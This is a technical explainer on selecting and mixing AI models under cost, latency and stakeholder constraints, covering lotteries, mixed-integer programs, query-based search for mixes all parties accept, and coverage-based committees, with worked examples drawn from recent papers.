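A curve of accuracy against resource use doesn't determine how much of the resource a buyer should use. *A Differential Theory of Quality–Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection* (Ignatov, 2026) applied eight common selection rules to 96 published lists of models that trade accuracy against one resource, such as latency or computing power. The rules picked a median of five different models per list. The pick that used the most of the resource typically used 19 times as much as the pick that used the least.

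One rule's choice changed on 94 of the 96 lists when the units changed, for instance from seconds to milliseconds. Ignatov concludes that a buyer who uses such a rule has unknowingly decided how much accuracy is worth.

He also looked at the models that were Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other model on the list was both better and cheaper. In the median list, 62.5% of these models were not the best choice at any price one might put on the resource. They lie below the line between two other models, like the model that scores 62 in the earlier example. (Ignatov measures error and resources on logarithmic scales, so the share could be different for a budget in dollars.)

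For buyers who can't name a price, Ignatov derives one from the shape of the curve, choosing the price that minimizes the worst-case regret when the true price is unknown. On the standard curve for a single resource, this means stopping where the error is twice what it would be with unlimited resources. This rule may suit a developer who must publish one model for many unknown customers. A company with a budget and a known product can usually do better by working out what a point of guarantee is worth to it.

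That question has a direct answer for a lottery, because a solver also computes how much the guarantee would rise with a slightly larger budget. The company should spend more as long as the increase is worth the money. In the Arena example, moving from the $0.69 lottery to the $1.61 one adds at most 7.3 points per dollar. Since the curve never gets steeper, every point on it is the best choice at some price per point of the guarantee, which isn't true of most of the models on Ignatov's lists.

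### Limits need a safety margin

When a limit affects the solution, the program chooses a lottery that just meets it. If the company allows 5% slow answers, the best lottery will usually have exactly 5% slow answers in the data. The true share of slow answers is then about as likely to be above the limit as below it.

In *When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails*, Hu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) measured how often the cheapest policy that meets its limits in a check breaks them on new requests. Each policy assigns requests to models and may decline to answer some. It had to keep its error rate below a limit and answer a minimum share of requests. The team built the policies on a fifth of the RouterBench data, checked them on another fifth, and used the rest to test the cheapest policy that passed. In 32% of the cases where a policy passed, the chosen one broke a limit on the new requests, by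 about 3 percentage points on average.

Choosing the cheapest policy makes this worse, because a policy that happened to do well in the check is more likely to look both cheap and acceptable. Requiring each policy to pass with 5 points to spare reduced the failure rate to 7%, and requiring 10 points reduced it to under 2%. Using more data for the check also helped. A more careful rule that Hu, Zhan and colleagues propose brought failures below 1%, but when average cost was the target, the policies it chose cost more than twice as much per request as the cheapest ones.

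Lotteries have the same problem with any limit based on measurements, such as latency or benchmark scores. Cost is also uncertain, because prices are known but the number of tokens each model will use is not. A company that has promised at most 5% slow answers might therefore set the limit in the program to 4%, or lower if it has timed only a few hundred answers.

### Caps on single requests and fixed fees

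A limit on average cost still allows individual requests to be very expensive. The four-model lottery averages 1.61 dollars per million tokens, but one request in fifteen costs 15 dollars per million. If a company can't accept that price for any request, it can remove Opus 4 before solving the program.

A cap in cents per request is harder because the cost depends on the length of the request and the answer, so a model may meet the cap for a short question but exceed it for a long document. The company can limit the length of answers, or compute separate probabilities for short and long requests under a shared budget. The second option still gives a linear program, but the company has to measure each request before drawing a model, which is a simple form of routing.

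A linear program can't represent fixed fees. Suppose contracts and maintenance cost 500 dollars a month for each supplier. The lottery's four models come from four suppliers, so at one billion input tokens a month it costs 1,608 dollars for tokens and 2,000 in fees, or 3,608 in total. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone costs 1,250 dollars for tokens and 500 in fees, or 1,750 in total. At 100 billion tokens, the fees are a small part of either total.

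The fee is hard to model because it jumps from zero to 500 dollars as soon as a supplier gets any traffic. To represent this jump, an analyst adds a variable z for each supplier that can only be 0 or 1, requires pᵢ ≤ z for each of the supplier's models, and adds 500 × z to the monthly cost. The result is a mixed-integer linear program. Solvers for these problems try different values of the 0-or-1 variables and discard groups of values that can't beat the best solution found so far.

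### At most three models

A company may also want to limit how many models it tests and maintains. A limit of three again needs a yes-or-no variable zᵢ for each model, with pᵢ ≤ zᵢ and the zᵢ adding up to at most three. Afiouni, Černý and colleagues (2024) study this problem for games in general in *Commitment to Sparse Strategies in Two-Player Games*. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

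This is not a serious obstacle for a leaderboard of 23 models, which has only 1,771 possible sets of three. An analyst can solve an ordinary linear program for each set and keep the best. But choosing ten models out of 50 gives about ten billion sets.

Afiouni and colleagues show that a search that starts with the best single model and then adds whichever one helps most can fail, because a model may be useful only in combination with another. For example, two factions in Profile 1 rank six models in opposite orders, and at radius 1 every single model has a guarantee of 0%. If the search starts with c, adding any one other model still gives 0%, so the search may stop there. But a and f together have a guarantee of 25%.

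Deleting models from the full lottery isn't reliable either. Afiouni and colleagues construct games in which the best set of two actions and the best set of three share no actions. For the Arena lottery, deleting Opus 4 shows that some three-model lottery guarantees at least 37.2%, but the best three-model lottery could use quite different models.

Companies might also prefer equal shares because they are easier to manage, but equal shares can lower the guarantee when there are few models. In the English-Spanish example, the best lottery gives Model 1 two thirds and Model 2 one third, with a guarantee of 40%. An equal split guarantees only 35%. Dividing the traffic into a larger number of equal blocks doesn't always help. With three blocks, the company can reach 40% by giving two to Model 1, but with four blocks it can guarantee at most 35%.

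In tests on random games and security problems such as planning patrols, Afiouni and colleagues often kept about 90% of the best possible value with only a few actions. This is encouraging, but the percentage doesn't carry over to lotteries, because a lottery's best possible margin is zero or negative and 90% of that has no useful meaning.

### Does theory explain why the sets are small?

Khalaf and colleagues prove that a lottery with few models can come close to the best guarantee, and they say this supports the pattern of small sets in their experiments. For m models, K groups, a radius ρ and a tolerance ε, measured as a margin, the number of models needed is at most the larger of

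(8/ε²) × ln(4m) and (32ρ²/ε²) × ln(8mK)

The proof draws models at random from the best lottery and uses their frequencies in the sample as a new lottery. With enough draws, the new lottery's margins against all rivals are probably close to the original ones, so at least one possible sample must give margins that close. *Stochastic Games with Distributional Entropy Objectives* (2026) credits the older, general result for zero-sum games to Lipton and Young and, independently, to Althöfer.

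The theorem doesn't explain the four-model Arena lottery. It requires a radius no larger than the smallest group's share, which is 6.9% for Chinese prompts, while the four-model lottery uses a radius of 1. Even within that range, the bound is too weak to limit a lottery over 23 models. At ε = 1, the largest tolerance the theorem allows, the first expression is 8 × ln(92), or about 36, which is more than the number of models on the list. That tolerance also lets the guarantee be up to 50 percentage points below the best one, which any single model can achieve.

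For a more useful tolerance of 5 percentage points, ε is 0.1 and the bound is about 3,600 models. The bound would rule something out only if the leaderboard had more than 8,300 models.

A simpler version of the proof removes the restriction on the radius. If the sample's margin is at most ε worse than the original's against every rival in every group, its guarantee is close to the original's for any choice of group weights. Slightly more than (2/ε²) × ln(mK) draws are enough to achieve this. For the Arena data and a tolerance of 5 points, that is still about 900 draws. The small sets are therefore an empirical finding about these models and votes, and a different leaderboard could produce larger ones.

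### Recomputing when prices and models change

The four-model lottery can no longer be used as published. Anthropic retired Opus 4 on its own platforms on 15 June 2026, and requests to retired models fail, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. Anthropic has also retired all the other Claude models in the Arena calculation. Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash on 1 June (Google, 2026).

A less obvious risk is that a provider may redirect requests to a different model. Releasebot reports that since 1 December 2026, Google has sent requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash and charged the latter's rates. A company that kept its old settings could now be sending 36.3% of its requests to a model that was not part of the calculation. Because the requests may still work, the company might not notice that its guarantee no longer applies.

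Providers may give users little time to react to a change. In September, Google wrote that the 2.5 models would remain available until further notice. On 2 November, it announced that this would change 29 days later. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models.

A price change can alter a lottery even when the models and votes stay the same. Gemini 4 Carbon's input and output rates both doubled when its introductory price ended on 30 November 2026. The smaller Gemini 4 Hydrogen costs 1.50 dollars per million input tokens and 7.50 dollars per million output tokens. Suppose both models use the same number of tokens, and a company's November budget was just enough to send every request to Carbon. From December, the same budget covers Carbon for only 20% of requests, with Hydrogen answering the other 80%.

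Suppliers also sell the same model at different speeds. In April 2026, Google introduced Flex and Priority tiers, which let customers trade cost against latency. An analyst can enter each tier as a separate copy of the model, with the same margins but its own price and share of slow answers. The program then calculates how much traffic to send to each tier.

If a model's price or speed changes, the company only has to solve the program again, which takes seconds and requires no new votes. Adding a new model requires votes from every group. If a supplier withdraws a model, the company can immediately solve the program again without it. If no competitor can offer the model either, the company should also remove it from the list of rivals, since users can no longer choose it.

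## Mixing versions of a model to meet several parties' requirements

A company sets its own budget, but outside parties, such as a regulator or a large customer, can impose other limits on a lottery. A developer can sometimes split traffic between several versions of one model to meet limits that no single version meets. This doesn't require votes or rivals. Each party has a minimum standard, and the developer looks for probabilities of using each version that meet every standard on average.

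### Two versions, three limits

Training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests also makes it refuse some harmless ones. *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries* (Teh and Goldberg, 2026) describes a chatbot with two versions. The strict version gives a harmful reply to 0.2% of risky prompts and refuses 12% of harmless requests. The lenient version has rates of 1% and 2%. A safety team allows at most 0.5% harmful replies, and a hospital that uses the chatbot allows at most 9% refusals of harmless requests. Neither version meets both limits, because the strict one refuses too many harmless requests and the lenient one gives too many harmful replies.

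Suppose the developer sends a randomly chosen share s of conversations to the strict version. Both versions then receive the same kinds of prompts, so the overall rates are weighted averages:

- harmful replies: 0.2% × s + 1% × (1 − s) = 1% − 0.8% × s
- needless refusals: 12% × s + 2% × (1 − s) = 2% + 10% × s

The share s must be at least 62.5% to meet the safety team's limit and at most 70% to meet the hospital's, so any share in that range meets both. At two thirds, for instance, the rates are about 0.47% and 8.7%.

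Suppose a regulator now caps harmful replies at 0.3%. To meet that cap, the strict version's share of the mix must be at least 87.5%, which the hospital won't accept, so no mix satisfies all three parties.

| Strict share | Harmful replies | Needless refusals | Who rejects the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 62.5% | above 0.5% | below 8.25% | safety team, regulator |
| 62.5% to 70% | 0.5% to 0.44% | 8.25% to 9% | regulator |
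| between 70% and 87.5% | 0.44% to 0.3% | 9% to 10.75% | hospital, regulator |
| 87.5% or more | 0.3% or less | 10.75% or more | hospital |

### Parties that only answer yes or no

If the developer knows every rate and limit, a linear program finds a suitable mix or shows that there is none, just as it does for limits on cost. But a customer may refuse to share its private test data, and a regulator's standard may exist only as legal text. Such parties can still test a proposed mix and say whether it passes.

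Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026) introduced a model of this situation in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*. The developer proposes a mix to one party at a time and learns only whether that party accepts it. Each answer can require an evaluation run or a human review, so the aim is to ask as few questions as possible.

The method relies on the fact that every mix of two versions is a point on a line from all-lenient to all-strict. The hospital accepts any mix with up to 70% of the strict version, and the regulator accepts any mix with at least 87.5%.

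With three versions, the possible mixes form a triangle. Each corner is a mix that sends all the traffic to one version, and mixes that send more traffic to that version lie closer to its corner. A party's average rate changes steadily along any straight path through the triangle, so all mixes with the same rate lie on one straight line. The line where the rate equals the party's limit separates the mixes the party accepts from those it rejects. With more versions, the boundary is a flat surface in a higher-dimensional space, and the region on one side of it is called a half-space.

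The mixes that everyone accepts are those on every party's accepted side. In an example from Choo and colleagues, three parties each score three versions and require a minimum average score.

| Party | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Minimum | Average for a mix of 25%, 60% and 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

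All three parties accept this mix, but no single version or mix of two versions is acceptable to all three.

### Finding a mix that everyone accepts

The developer can find the hospital's limit by repeatedly asking about the midpoint of the remaining range, which halves the range each time. The hospital accepts the lenient version and rejects the strict one. It then accepts a mix that is 50% strict, rejects 75%, accepts 62.5% and accepts 68.75%, so its limit lies between 68.75% and 75%.

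With m versions, the developer first asks the party about each version alone, then runs m − 1 searches of this kind, each between a version that the party accepts and one that it rejects. The m − 1 crossing points determine the party's whole boundary. In *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, Teh and Goldberg (2026) give a total of 109 questions per party for ten versions when scores and limits come in steps of 1/32. These are ten questions about single versions and nine searches of 11 questions each. Some restriction on precision is necessary because, if limits could be any real number, two parties might agree on exactly one mix, and no finite series of yes-or-no answers could always find it.

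The developer doesn't always have to learn every boundary. The basic procedure of Choo and colleagues works as follows:

1. Propose a mix that satisfies all the boundaries learned so far.
2. Ask the remaining parties about it, one by one.
3. If they all accept, stop. If one rejects, learn that party's boundary in full and return to step 1.
4. If no mix satisfies the boundaries learned so far, stop and report that no mix can satisfy everyone.

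In the best case, everyone accepts the first proposal, and the n parties answer one question each. No method that is always right can confirm a unanimous mix with fewer than n questions. In the worst case, the number of questions grows in proportion to n² + n × m × log(1/ε), where ε is the step size.

Choo and colleagues also give a randomised procedure that learns about m³ × log n boundaries on average, a small fraction of the total when there are many parties and few versions. But it may have to check its proposals with all the parties about m × log n times. With three versions, 1,000 parties and steps of 1/32, these checks require roughly 21,000 answers, ignoring constant factors. Learning every boundary would take 25,000, so the checks cancel most of the saving. A good first guess, for example from the developer's own tests, may save more answers than a clever procedure.

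If no mix of m versions satisfies everyone, some group of at most m parties already has conflicting requirements. In the chatbot example, these are the hospital and the regulator. Choo and colleagues conclude that the developer should then change the versions instead of continuing to search for a mix. The developer can also use the boundaries to work out how large a change is necessary. If the strict version refused 10% of harmless requests instead of 12%, a mix with 87.5% weight on the strict version would just meet all three limits.

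These counts assume that every answer is correct, which is optimistic when a party estimates a rate from a sample. Suppose the safety team tests the two-thirds mix on 1,000 risky prompts and rejects it if more than five replies are harmful. The mix's true rate of 0.47% is within the limit, but the team would reject it about a third of the time.

Repeating each question and taking the majority answer helps if the errors are independent. If each answer is wrong 10% of the time, a formula in both papers by Teh and Goldberg requires asking each question 25 times to get all 109 answers right with 95% probability, for a total of 2,725 questions for one party. Repetition doesn't help if a party reuses the same flawed test or rejects acceptable mixes to get a better deal.

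### Leaving as few parties dissatisfied as possible

When no mix satisfies everyone, a developer still has to deploy something in the meantime, and keeping the old version is one of the options. In their October paper, Teh and Goldberg therefore look for the mix that the fewest parties reject.

In the chatbot example, the minimum is one rejection. Only the regulator objects when the mix is 62.5% to 70% strict, and only the hospital objects when it is 87.5% or more strict. Both outcomes have the same number of rejections, although a regulator may be able to block the release and a hospital can only take its business elsewhere.

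#### Hard in general, manageable with few versions

Finding the minimum can be hard even for a developer who knows every party's scores and limits. Choo and colleagues showed that the problem is NP-hard, and Teh and Goldberg later proved that it is also APX-hard. So unless P = NP, no fast method can get arbitrarily close to the minimum in every case.

The proof starts from the known hard problem of choosing the fewest nodes in a network so that every link touches a chosen node. Each node becomes a version of the model, and one party requires that version to get a minimum share of traffic. Each link becomes a large bloc of parties that do not allow both of the link's versions to get their minimum shares. The parties whose requirements the best mix fails to meet correspond to the chosen nodes.

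The proof needs a separate version for every node, but most developers have only a few. At least one best mix always lies at a point where enough boundaries cross, so a computer can find one by checking every such point. With 500 parties, there are at most about 126,000 points for three versions, but there could be about six billion billion for ten.

#### Asking a random sample of parties

A developer with thousands of customers can't ask them all. It can instead draw k parties at random, learn their boundaries and choose the mix that the fewest of them reject. Teh and Goldberg prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of rejections among all n parties exceeds the minimum by at most

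8n × √((m × ln(2ek/m) + ln(8/δ)) / k)

This excess, as a share of all parties, doesn't depend on n, so a developer with a million customers needs no larger sample than one with a thousand.

But the formula is a poor guide to how many parties to ask. With three versions, it requires about 1.25 million draws to guarantee, at 95% confidence, that the excess is at most 5% of parties. Much smaller samples did well in Teh and Goldberg's tests, which used 40 synthetic populations of 500 parties with random preferences over three versions. In each population, 85% of the parties accepted a particular mix and 15% rejected it. The parties that accepted it did so by a clear margin in half of the populations and only narrowly in the other half.

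| Parties sampled | Extra rejections, clear margins | Extra rejections, narrow margins |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6.8% of all parties | 6.3% |
| 120 | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| 480 | 0.4% | 0.2% |

These are averages, and individual samples can do much worse. With 30 parties and clear margins, one sample in twenty led to more than 19% extra rejections.

When there are many versions, Teh and Goldberg propose using a linear program that penalises a mix for each party that rejects it or accepts it only narrowly. With 120 sampled parties and a required margin of 0.05, this program led to 0.5% extra rejections when margins were clear. It beat the exact method because that method tends to pick a mix right at some party's limit, where similar parties outside the sample may reject it. But when most parties were close to their limits, the same program led to 9.2% extra rejections.

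#### A fixed panel promises nothing to the others

Many developers consult the same internal teams and large customers every time. Teh and Goldberg prove that, with three or more versions, consulting a fixed panel like this guarantees nothing for the parties left out. A deterministic method that consults only K of the n parties can produce n − K more rejections than necessary, no matter how many questions those K parties answer.

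In the proof's bad case, every panel member accepts any mix of versions 1 and 2 but no mix that includes version 3. If the developer uses this information to pick anything other than version 1 alone, everyone outside the panel might accept only version 1. If the developer picks version 1 alone, they might accept only version 2. Either way, every outsider rejects the choice, although all n parties would have accepted another version. Asking the panel more questions can't reveal which version that is.

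Such a case is extreme. In the synthetic populations, panels of 100 randomly drawn parties led to about eight extra rejections on average, compared with a worst case of 400. But because the panels were random, the tests don't show how well a panel of large customers would represent small ones.

Random sampling has the opposite weakness, because it can miss a party that matters more than the rest. If a developer has 1,000 customers and one regulator, 120 random draws miss the regulator 89% of the time. The developer should always ask every party whose approval is mandatory, and sample only from the others.

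### Measuring how badly a mix misses a limit

Counting rejections doesn't measure how far a mix exceeds a party's limit. In the chatbot example, only the hospital rejects a mix with 87.5% strict, and the same is true of the strict version on its own. The mix exceeds the hospital's limit by 1.75 percentage points, while the strict version exceeds it by 3. In their November paper, Teh and Goldberg therefore minimise the size of the violations.

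Yes-or-no answers don't show how much a party cares about a percentage point, so the paper measures each violation as a distance between mixes. With two versions, this distance is proportional to the share of traffic that would have to move to reach the party's limit. The paper then combines all parties' violations into a power mean by raising each violation to a power p, averaging the results and taking the p-th root. At p = 1, this is the ordinary average, and higher values of p give more weight to the largest violations.

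In the chatbot example, minimising the largest violation gives the strict version a 78.75% share, halfway between the hospital's limit and the regulator's. Harmful replies are then 0.37% and needless refusals 9.9%. Both the hospital and the regulator reject this mix, so reducing the largest violation raises the number of rejections from one to two. The ordinary average can't be used to choose between strict shares from 70% to 87.5%, because it is the same for all of them.

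This compromise also contains a hidden judgement about how serious each kind of error is. It exceeds the regulator's limit on harmful replies by 0.07 percentage points and the hospital's limit on refusals by 0.875 points. The distance measure treats these excesses as equal because correcting either one would require shifting 8.75% of the traffic between the two versions. One point of harmful replies therefore counts as much as 12.5 points of refusals. That ratio comes from the versions' error rates, and nobody has decided that it reflects how serious the errors are.

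Once the developer knows the boundaries, this problem is much easier to solve than minimising rejections because it is convex, and standard solvers can handle it even with many versions. But for some parties, no number of questions can determine the distances. Suppose there are three versions, and a customer accepts version 1 but rejects any mix that includes version 2 or 3. The developer can't tell from its answers whether it minds version 2 more than version 3. In such cases, Teh and Goldberg assume the largest violation that fits the answers. They prove that no method that relies only on such answers can improve the worst case by more than a constant factor.

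Teh and Goldberg also tested how to divide a fixed number of questions among parties. The synthetic populations had 1,000 parties and ten versions, and the developer could ask 3,200 questions in total. In one population with five conflicting blocs, the best of the tested options was to ask 80 parties 40 questions each, although learning a party's boundary exactly takes 109 questions. The result was 0.006 worse than the best possible power mean at p = 2. Learning five parties' boundaries exactly, or asking 320 parties ten questions each, left the result about six times as far from the best. But when the parties' limits were moved closer to the middle of their scales, asking 320 parties worked as well as asking 80, so a developer can't assume the same split will work best elsewhere.

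Another synthetic test, with 300 parties and six versions, compared the two extremes of p. Minimising the largest violation instead of the average reduced the largest from 0.391 to 0.225 but raised the average from 0.047 to 0.066. Teh and Goldberg say they chose the populations to make such effects visible, not as evidence about real deployments. In their November paper, they leave a study with real parties, whose answers may be uncertain or strategic, to future work.

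### Requirements that an average can't meet

A mix's rate is exactly the weighted average of its versions' rates, so averaging is the right way to check whether the mix meets a limit on a rate. This includes limits that cover only some users, such as a limit on the rate of harmful replies to teenagers.

But each conversation goes to a single version, so no user experiences the average. Under the two-thirds mix, a third of conversations go to the lenient version, whose rate of harmful replies is twice the safety team's limit. These conversations produce 71% of harmful replies. If a party objects to any user being given the lenient version, the strict version's lower rate in other conversations doesn't address that objection.

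The half-space model can represent this objection only as a veto. The party accepts only mixes that give the lenient version no traffic, so satisfying that party means removing the version. If the developer only minimises rejections or violations, the resulting mix may still include it. Teh and Goldberg warn in the November paper that minimising violations is "no substitute for safety requirements that must hold without exception". They recommend imposing such requirements as constraints on the mixes under consideration. For a veto, the developer can delete the version before computing a mix.

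Teh and Goldberg's model in the October paper excludes parties whose acceptance depends on how much outcomes vary, on uncertainty about the probabilities themselves, or on giving small probabilities extra weight. They defend the half-space as a standard starting point, comparable to linear models in statistics. Their sampling guarantee extends to some more complicated kinds of acceptance, but several of their other methods depend on straight boundaries.

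The procedure of Choo and colleagues can fail when a party wants consistent behaviour. Suppose a school would accept either the strict or the lenient version but rejects every mix of the two because it doesn't want its pupils to get different treatment at random. To find the boundary of what a party accepts, the procedure first checks whether the party accepts each version alone. Because the school accepts both, the procedure treats every mix as acceptable and may return one that the school would reject. A developer can catch this error by asking every party about the final mix before deploying it.

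## Choosing a fixed set of models that cover each other's failures

A lottery sends each request to a single model. Some companies can instead run several models on the same request and keep the best answer, for example by testing the code the models write or having a designer pick from several drafts. Such a company needs a committee, which is a fixed set of a few models without probabilities. A committee does as well on each task as its best member does, so a model that is weak overall can still be valuable if it succeeds where the others fail.

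### Coverage and the rescue rate

For tasks with right and wrong answers, a committee's coverage is the share of tasks that at least one member solves. Suppose a company already uses model A, wants to add a second model, and tests the candidates on 100 tasks.

| Model | Tasks solved | A's 20 failures that it solves | Coverage together with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | | 80% |
| B | 78 | 2 | 82% |
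| C | 60 | 15 | 95% |

B is almost as good as A but fails on nearly the same tasks. C is much worse on its own, but A and C together score 13 points higher than A and B together.

The value a model adds is the committee's miss rate times the model's rescue rate, which is the share of the committee's failures that the model solves. A misses 20% of the tasks, and C solves 75% of those, so C adds 0.20 × 0.75, or 15 percentage points. B's rescue rate is 10%, so it adds 2 points. A and C together miss 5% of the tasks, so a third model can add at most 5 points, however accurate it is.

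### Adding one model at a time

The greedy algorithm starts with the model that solves the most tasks, then repeatedly adds the model that solves the most tasks still unsolved, until the committee is full.

The greedy algorithm can miss the best committee. Suppose model X solves tasks 1 to 50, Y solves tasks 51 to 100, and G solves tasks 26 to 76. When choosing two models, the algorithm starts with G, which solves 51 tasks, then adds X to reach 76. X and Y together solve all 100.

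However, the greedy algorithm can't do much worse than that. With k places to fill, it always reaches at least 1 − (1 − 1/k)^k of the best possible coverage, which is 75% for two models, 70% for three, and falls towards 63% for large committees. At each step, adding all k members of the best committee would close the gap between the current coverage and the best possible, so at least one of them must close at least 1/k of it on its own. The greedy algorithm picks a model that closes at least as much, so after k steps at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original gap remains.

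Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee more than 63% of the best possible coverage in general. But computing time is rarely a problem with a shortlist of models. In *Efficient Ensemble Selection from Binary and Pairwise Feedback*, Neoh, Teh and colleagues (2026) checked all 6.9 billion seven-model committees from a pool of 89 candidates in about five minutes on one large server. Running the candidates on the tasks and grading their answers costs far more than this search.

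### Testing candidates where the committee fails

Neoh and colleagues reduce the number of tests by trying new candidates only on tasks that the current committee misses. If the committee misses 20% of tasks, a company can estimate a candidate's added value to within one percentage point by measuring its rescue rate, the share of those missed tasks it solves, to within five points. Each candidate then needs about 1/25 as many tests, because the number of tests grows with the inverse square of the margin of error. The method also drops a candidate once its rescue rate is clearly below the best candidate's, and it keeps the 63% guarantee apart from a small error that the company chooses.

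The company still has to find the committee's failures, and at a 20% miss rate it must run the committee on five tasks on average to find one. It can then test every candidate on that task. The method saves nothing when choosing the first member, because an empty committee fails every task. It also saves little when the candidates are nearly equal, since telling them apart takes many tests.

Neoh and colleagues tested this on 1,976 questions in Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Hindi and Thai. They took five small models, each specialised in one of these languages, and gave each model 20 different prompts. They dropped 11 model-prompt combinations that ran too slowly, which left 89 candidates. They used three quarters of the questions to choose committees and the rest to measure coverage.

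| Committee size | Greedy, tested on failures | Best of a random sample of committees | Candidates with the highest individual accuracy | Best possible on the test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64.3% | 58.6% | 56.2% | 68.8% |
| 5 | 73.7% | 69.9% | 61.4% | 80.0% |
| 7 | 79.3% | 75.6% | 65.2% | 85.4% |

(The last column is out of reach in practice, because Neoh and colleagues picked those committees with the test answers in hand.)

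Picking the most accurate candidates did badly because the top five were all the same Japanese model with different prompts. Removing those five from the pool raised the coverage of the three most accurate remaining candidates from 56% to 60%. The best possible coverage didn't change because the best committees included none of the five.

The pool was bound to show this effect because it consisted of single-language specialists, with 20 near-copies of each. General-purpose models from different companies would probably overlap more evenly. A buyer is most likely to have the same problem when several versions of one model fill the top of a leaderboard.

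The experiment gives weaker evidence that the method reduces testing. The figures in the table are for a budget of about one million look-ups of a candidate's result on a question, counting repeats. The training data contain only about 132,000 such results, so testing every candidate on every question once would have taken far fewer look-ups. When the budget was smaller, the method began to beat the most accurate individuals between 30,000 and 100,000 look-ups. Two simpler greedy methods also came within about one point of the method at every committee size.

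### When the company has to merge the answers

Coverage counts a task as solved if any model in the set solves it, which is only useful if someone can recognise the right answer. Neoh and colleagues give the example of a scientist who asks several models for hypotheses and is misled because one hypothesis is right and the others are plausible but wrong.

Many systems give the members' answers to another model, a summariser, which writes the final answer. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* that adding an inaccurate model can make this final answer less accurate. The greedy algorithm therefore loses its guarantee, which depends on an extra member never lowering the score, as is the case under the coverage measure.

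The best models to combine may also depend on what information the summariser already has. Zhang and colleagues construct a case with yes-or-no questions, four models and a summariser that has a private hint. Models 3 and 4 are each right 80% of the time. The answers of models 1 and 2 look like coin flips, but the correct answer is "yes" exactly when either one or all three of the hint and these two answers are "yes". Models 1 and 2 therefore let the summariser answer every question correctly, while no other pair gets it above 90%. They admit that the case is artificial, but in their tests on competition mathematics, the model that helped a summariser most was sometimes weak by itself. A company that uses a summariser should compare committees by the accuracy of the final answers.

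### Committees that beat every outside model

When people vote between answers, there is no right answer, so a committee of models is judged by users' preferences. It beats an outside model for a given user if the user prefers at least one member to that model. The committee's score is its lowest win rate against any outside model.

There may be no committee that beats every other committee of the same size. Suppose ten equal groups of users rank ten models in the same circular order but start at different models, so that the first group ranks them from 1 to 10, the second from 2 to 10 and then 1, and so on. The pair of models 1 and 5 loses to the pair 10 and 4 in eight of the ten groups. That pair loses by the same margin to 9 and 3, and so on around the circle.

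A committee is much easier to find if, for each outside model, only half of users need to prefer some member of the committee to that model. Voting theorists call such a committee a Condorcet winning set, and a Condorcet winner is a set of this kind with one member. Neoh and colleagues cite a 2025 theorem by Moses Charikar and colleagues showing that six candidates are always enough, however many voters and candidates there are. For the three groups of users who rank models A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two are enough, because two thirds of users prefer A or B to C.

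This result is remarkable for a leaderboard with hundreds of models, but a majority is a low standard for a committee. In Profile 1, where 60% of users rank six models from a to f and 40% rank them from f to a, model a alone is a Condorcet winning set, so the standard does not protect the minority that ranks a last. If the committee contains both a and f, every user prefers one of its members to every other model.

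Building a committee with a high score is harder than maximising coverage, because a model can add more to a larger committee than to a smaller one, and the greedy guarantee relies on this never happening. In Profile 1, c alone scores 40%, since the majority prefers a, and adding f leaves the score at 40%. But adding f to a committee of a and c raises the score from 60% to 100%.

Neoh and colleagues solve this by bringing back the game against an opponent, who gives each outside model, or rival, a weight. For fixed weights, the greedy algorithm works again. A failure is now a task on which some rival beats every committee member, and adding a candidate fixes it if the candidate does at least as well as that rival. After each round, the opponent puts more weight on the rivals that the latest committee lost to most often. The result is a lottery over all the committees found in these rounds.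 Its expected win rate against every rival is at least 63% of the best score any fixed committee of that size could reach, again apart from a small error.

They tested this on 37 models and 215 questions from LiveBench, a public benchmark, using the models' scores in place of votes. With three members, the lottery scored 95.4% on held-out questions, the same as the best fixed committee, while the three models with the best average ranks scored 88.9%. With seven members, the difference shrank to less than a point. These scores are high partly because ties count in the committee's favour, and on most types of question the models had only a few different scores. The test set has 108 questions, so the 6.5-point gain comes from seven of them.

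### A standard that rises with the size of the committee

A larger committee should leave fewer users dissatisfied. Under local stability, a rule from Haghtalab and colleagues, at most 1/k of users may prefer any one outside model to all k members of the committee. This means that the share of users who like at least one member as much as a given outside model must be at least half for a committee of two, two thirds for a committee of three, and 80% for a committee of five.

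In Profile 1, f is the favourite of 40% of users, so every stable committee of three must include it. The Bradley-Terry top two, a and b, are still acceptable as a committee of two because the limit for that size is one half. A leaderboard that starts with a, b and f meets the standard at every length, whereas Bradley-Terry puts f last.

#### From a lottery over committees to one committee

A lottery over committees can always meet this standard on average. Imagine a game in which one player picks a committee of k models and an opponent picks a rival model that they hope users will prefer to every member. If the first player knew the opponent's probabilities, they could draw each of the k members using those same probabilities. The rival would then be one of k + 1 models drawn in the same way, so a given user would like it best at most one time in k + 1. By the minimax theorem, some lottery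 over committees guarantees this limit whatever the opponent picks. With k = 1, this is the maximal lottery's guarantee of 50%. With k = 5, on average at most one sixth of users prefer any given rival to the committee drawn.

But a leaderboard has to publish one list. Haghtalab and colleagues adapt a method that Zhihao Jiang and colleagues published in 2020, which turns such lotteries into a single committee:

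1. Compute a stable lottery over committees that are half the final size.
2. Choose the committee in it that satisfies the most users. A user is satisfied if the committee's best model for them is at least as good as the best model in a quarter of the lottery's draws.
3. Set the satisfied users aside and repeat the process for the rest, with half as many places as before.
4. Combine the committees from all the rounds.

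In each round, some committee in the lottery satisfies at least three quarters of the remaining users. At most a quarter of them are therefore left for the next round, while the number of places only halves.

If a satisfied user prefers an outside model to the chosen committee, they also prefer it to at least a quarter of the lottery's draws. Because the lottery over committees of j members is stable, on average at most 1/j of the round's users prefer that model to the committee drawn. So at most 4/j of them can prefer it to at least a quarter of the draws.

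| Round | Places | Users still unsatisfied, at most | Users who may prefer a given outside model, as a share of all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | k/2 | 100% | 8/k |
| 2 | k/4 | 25% | 4/k |
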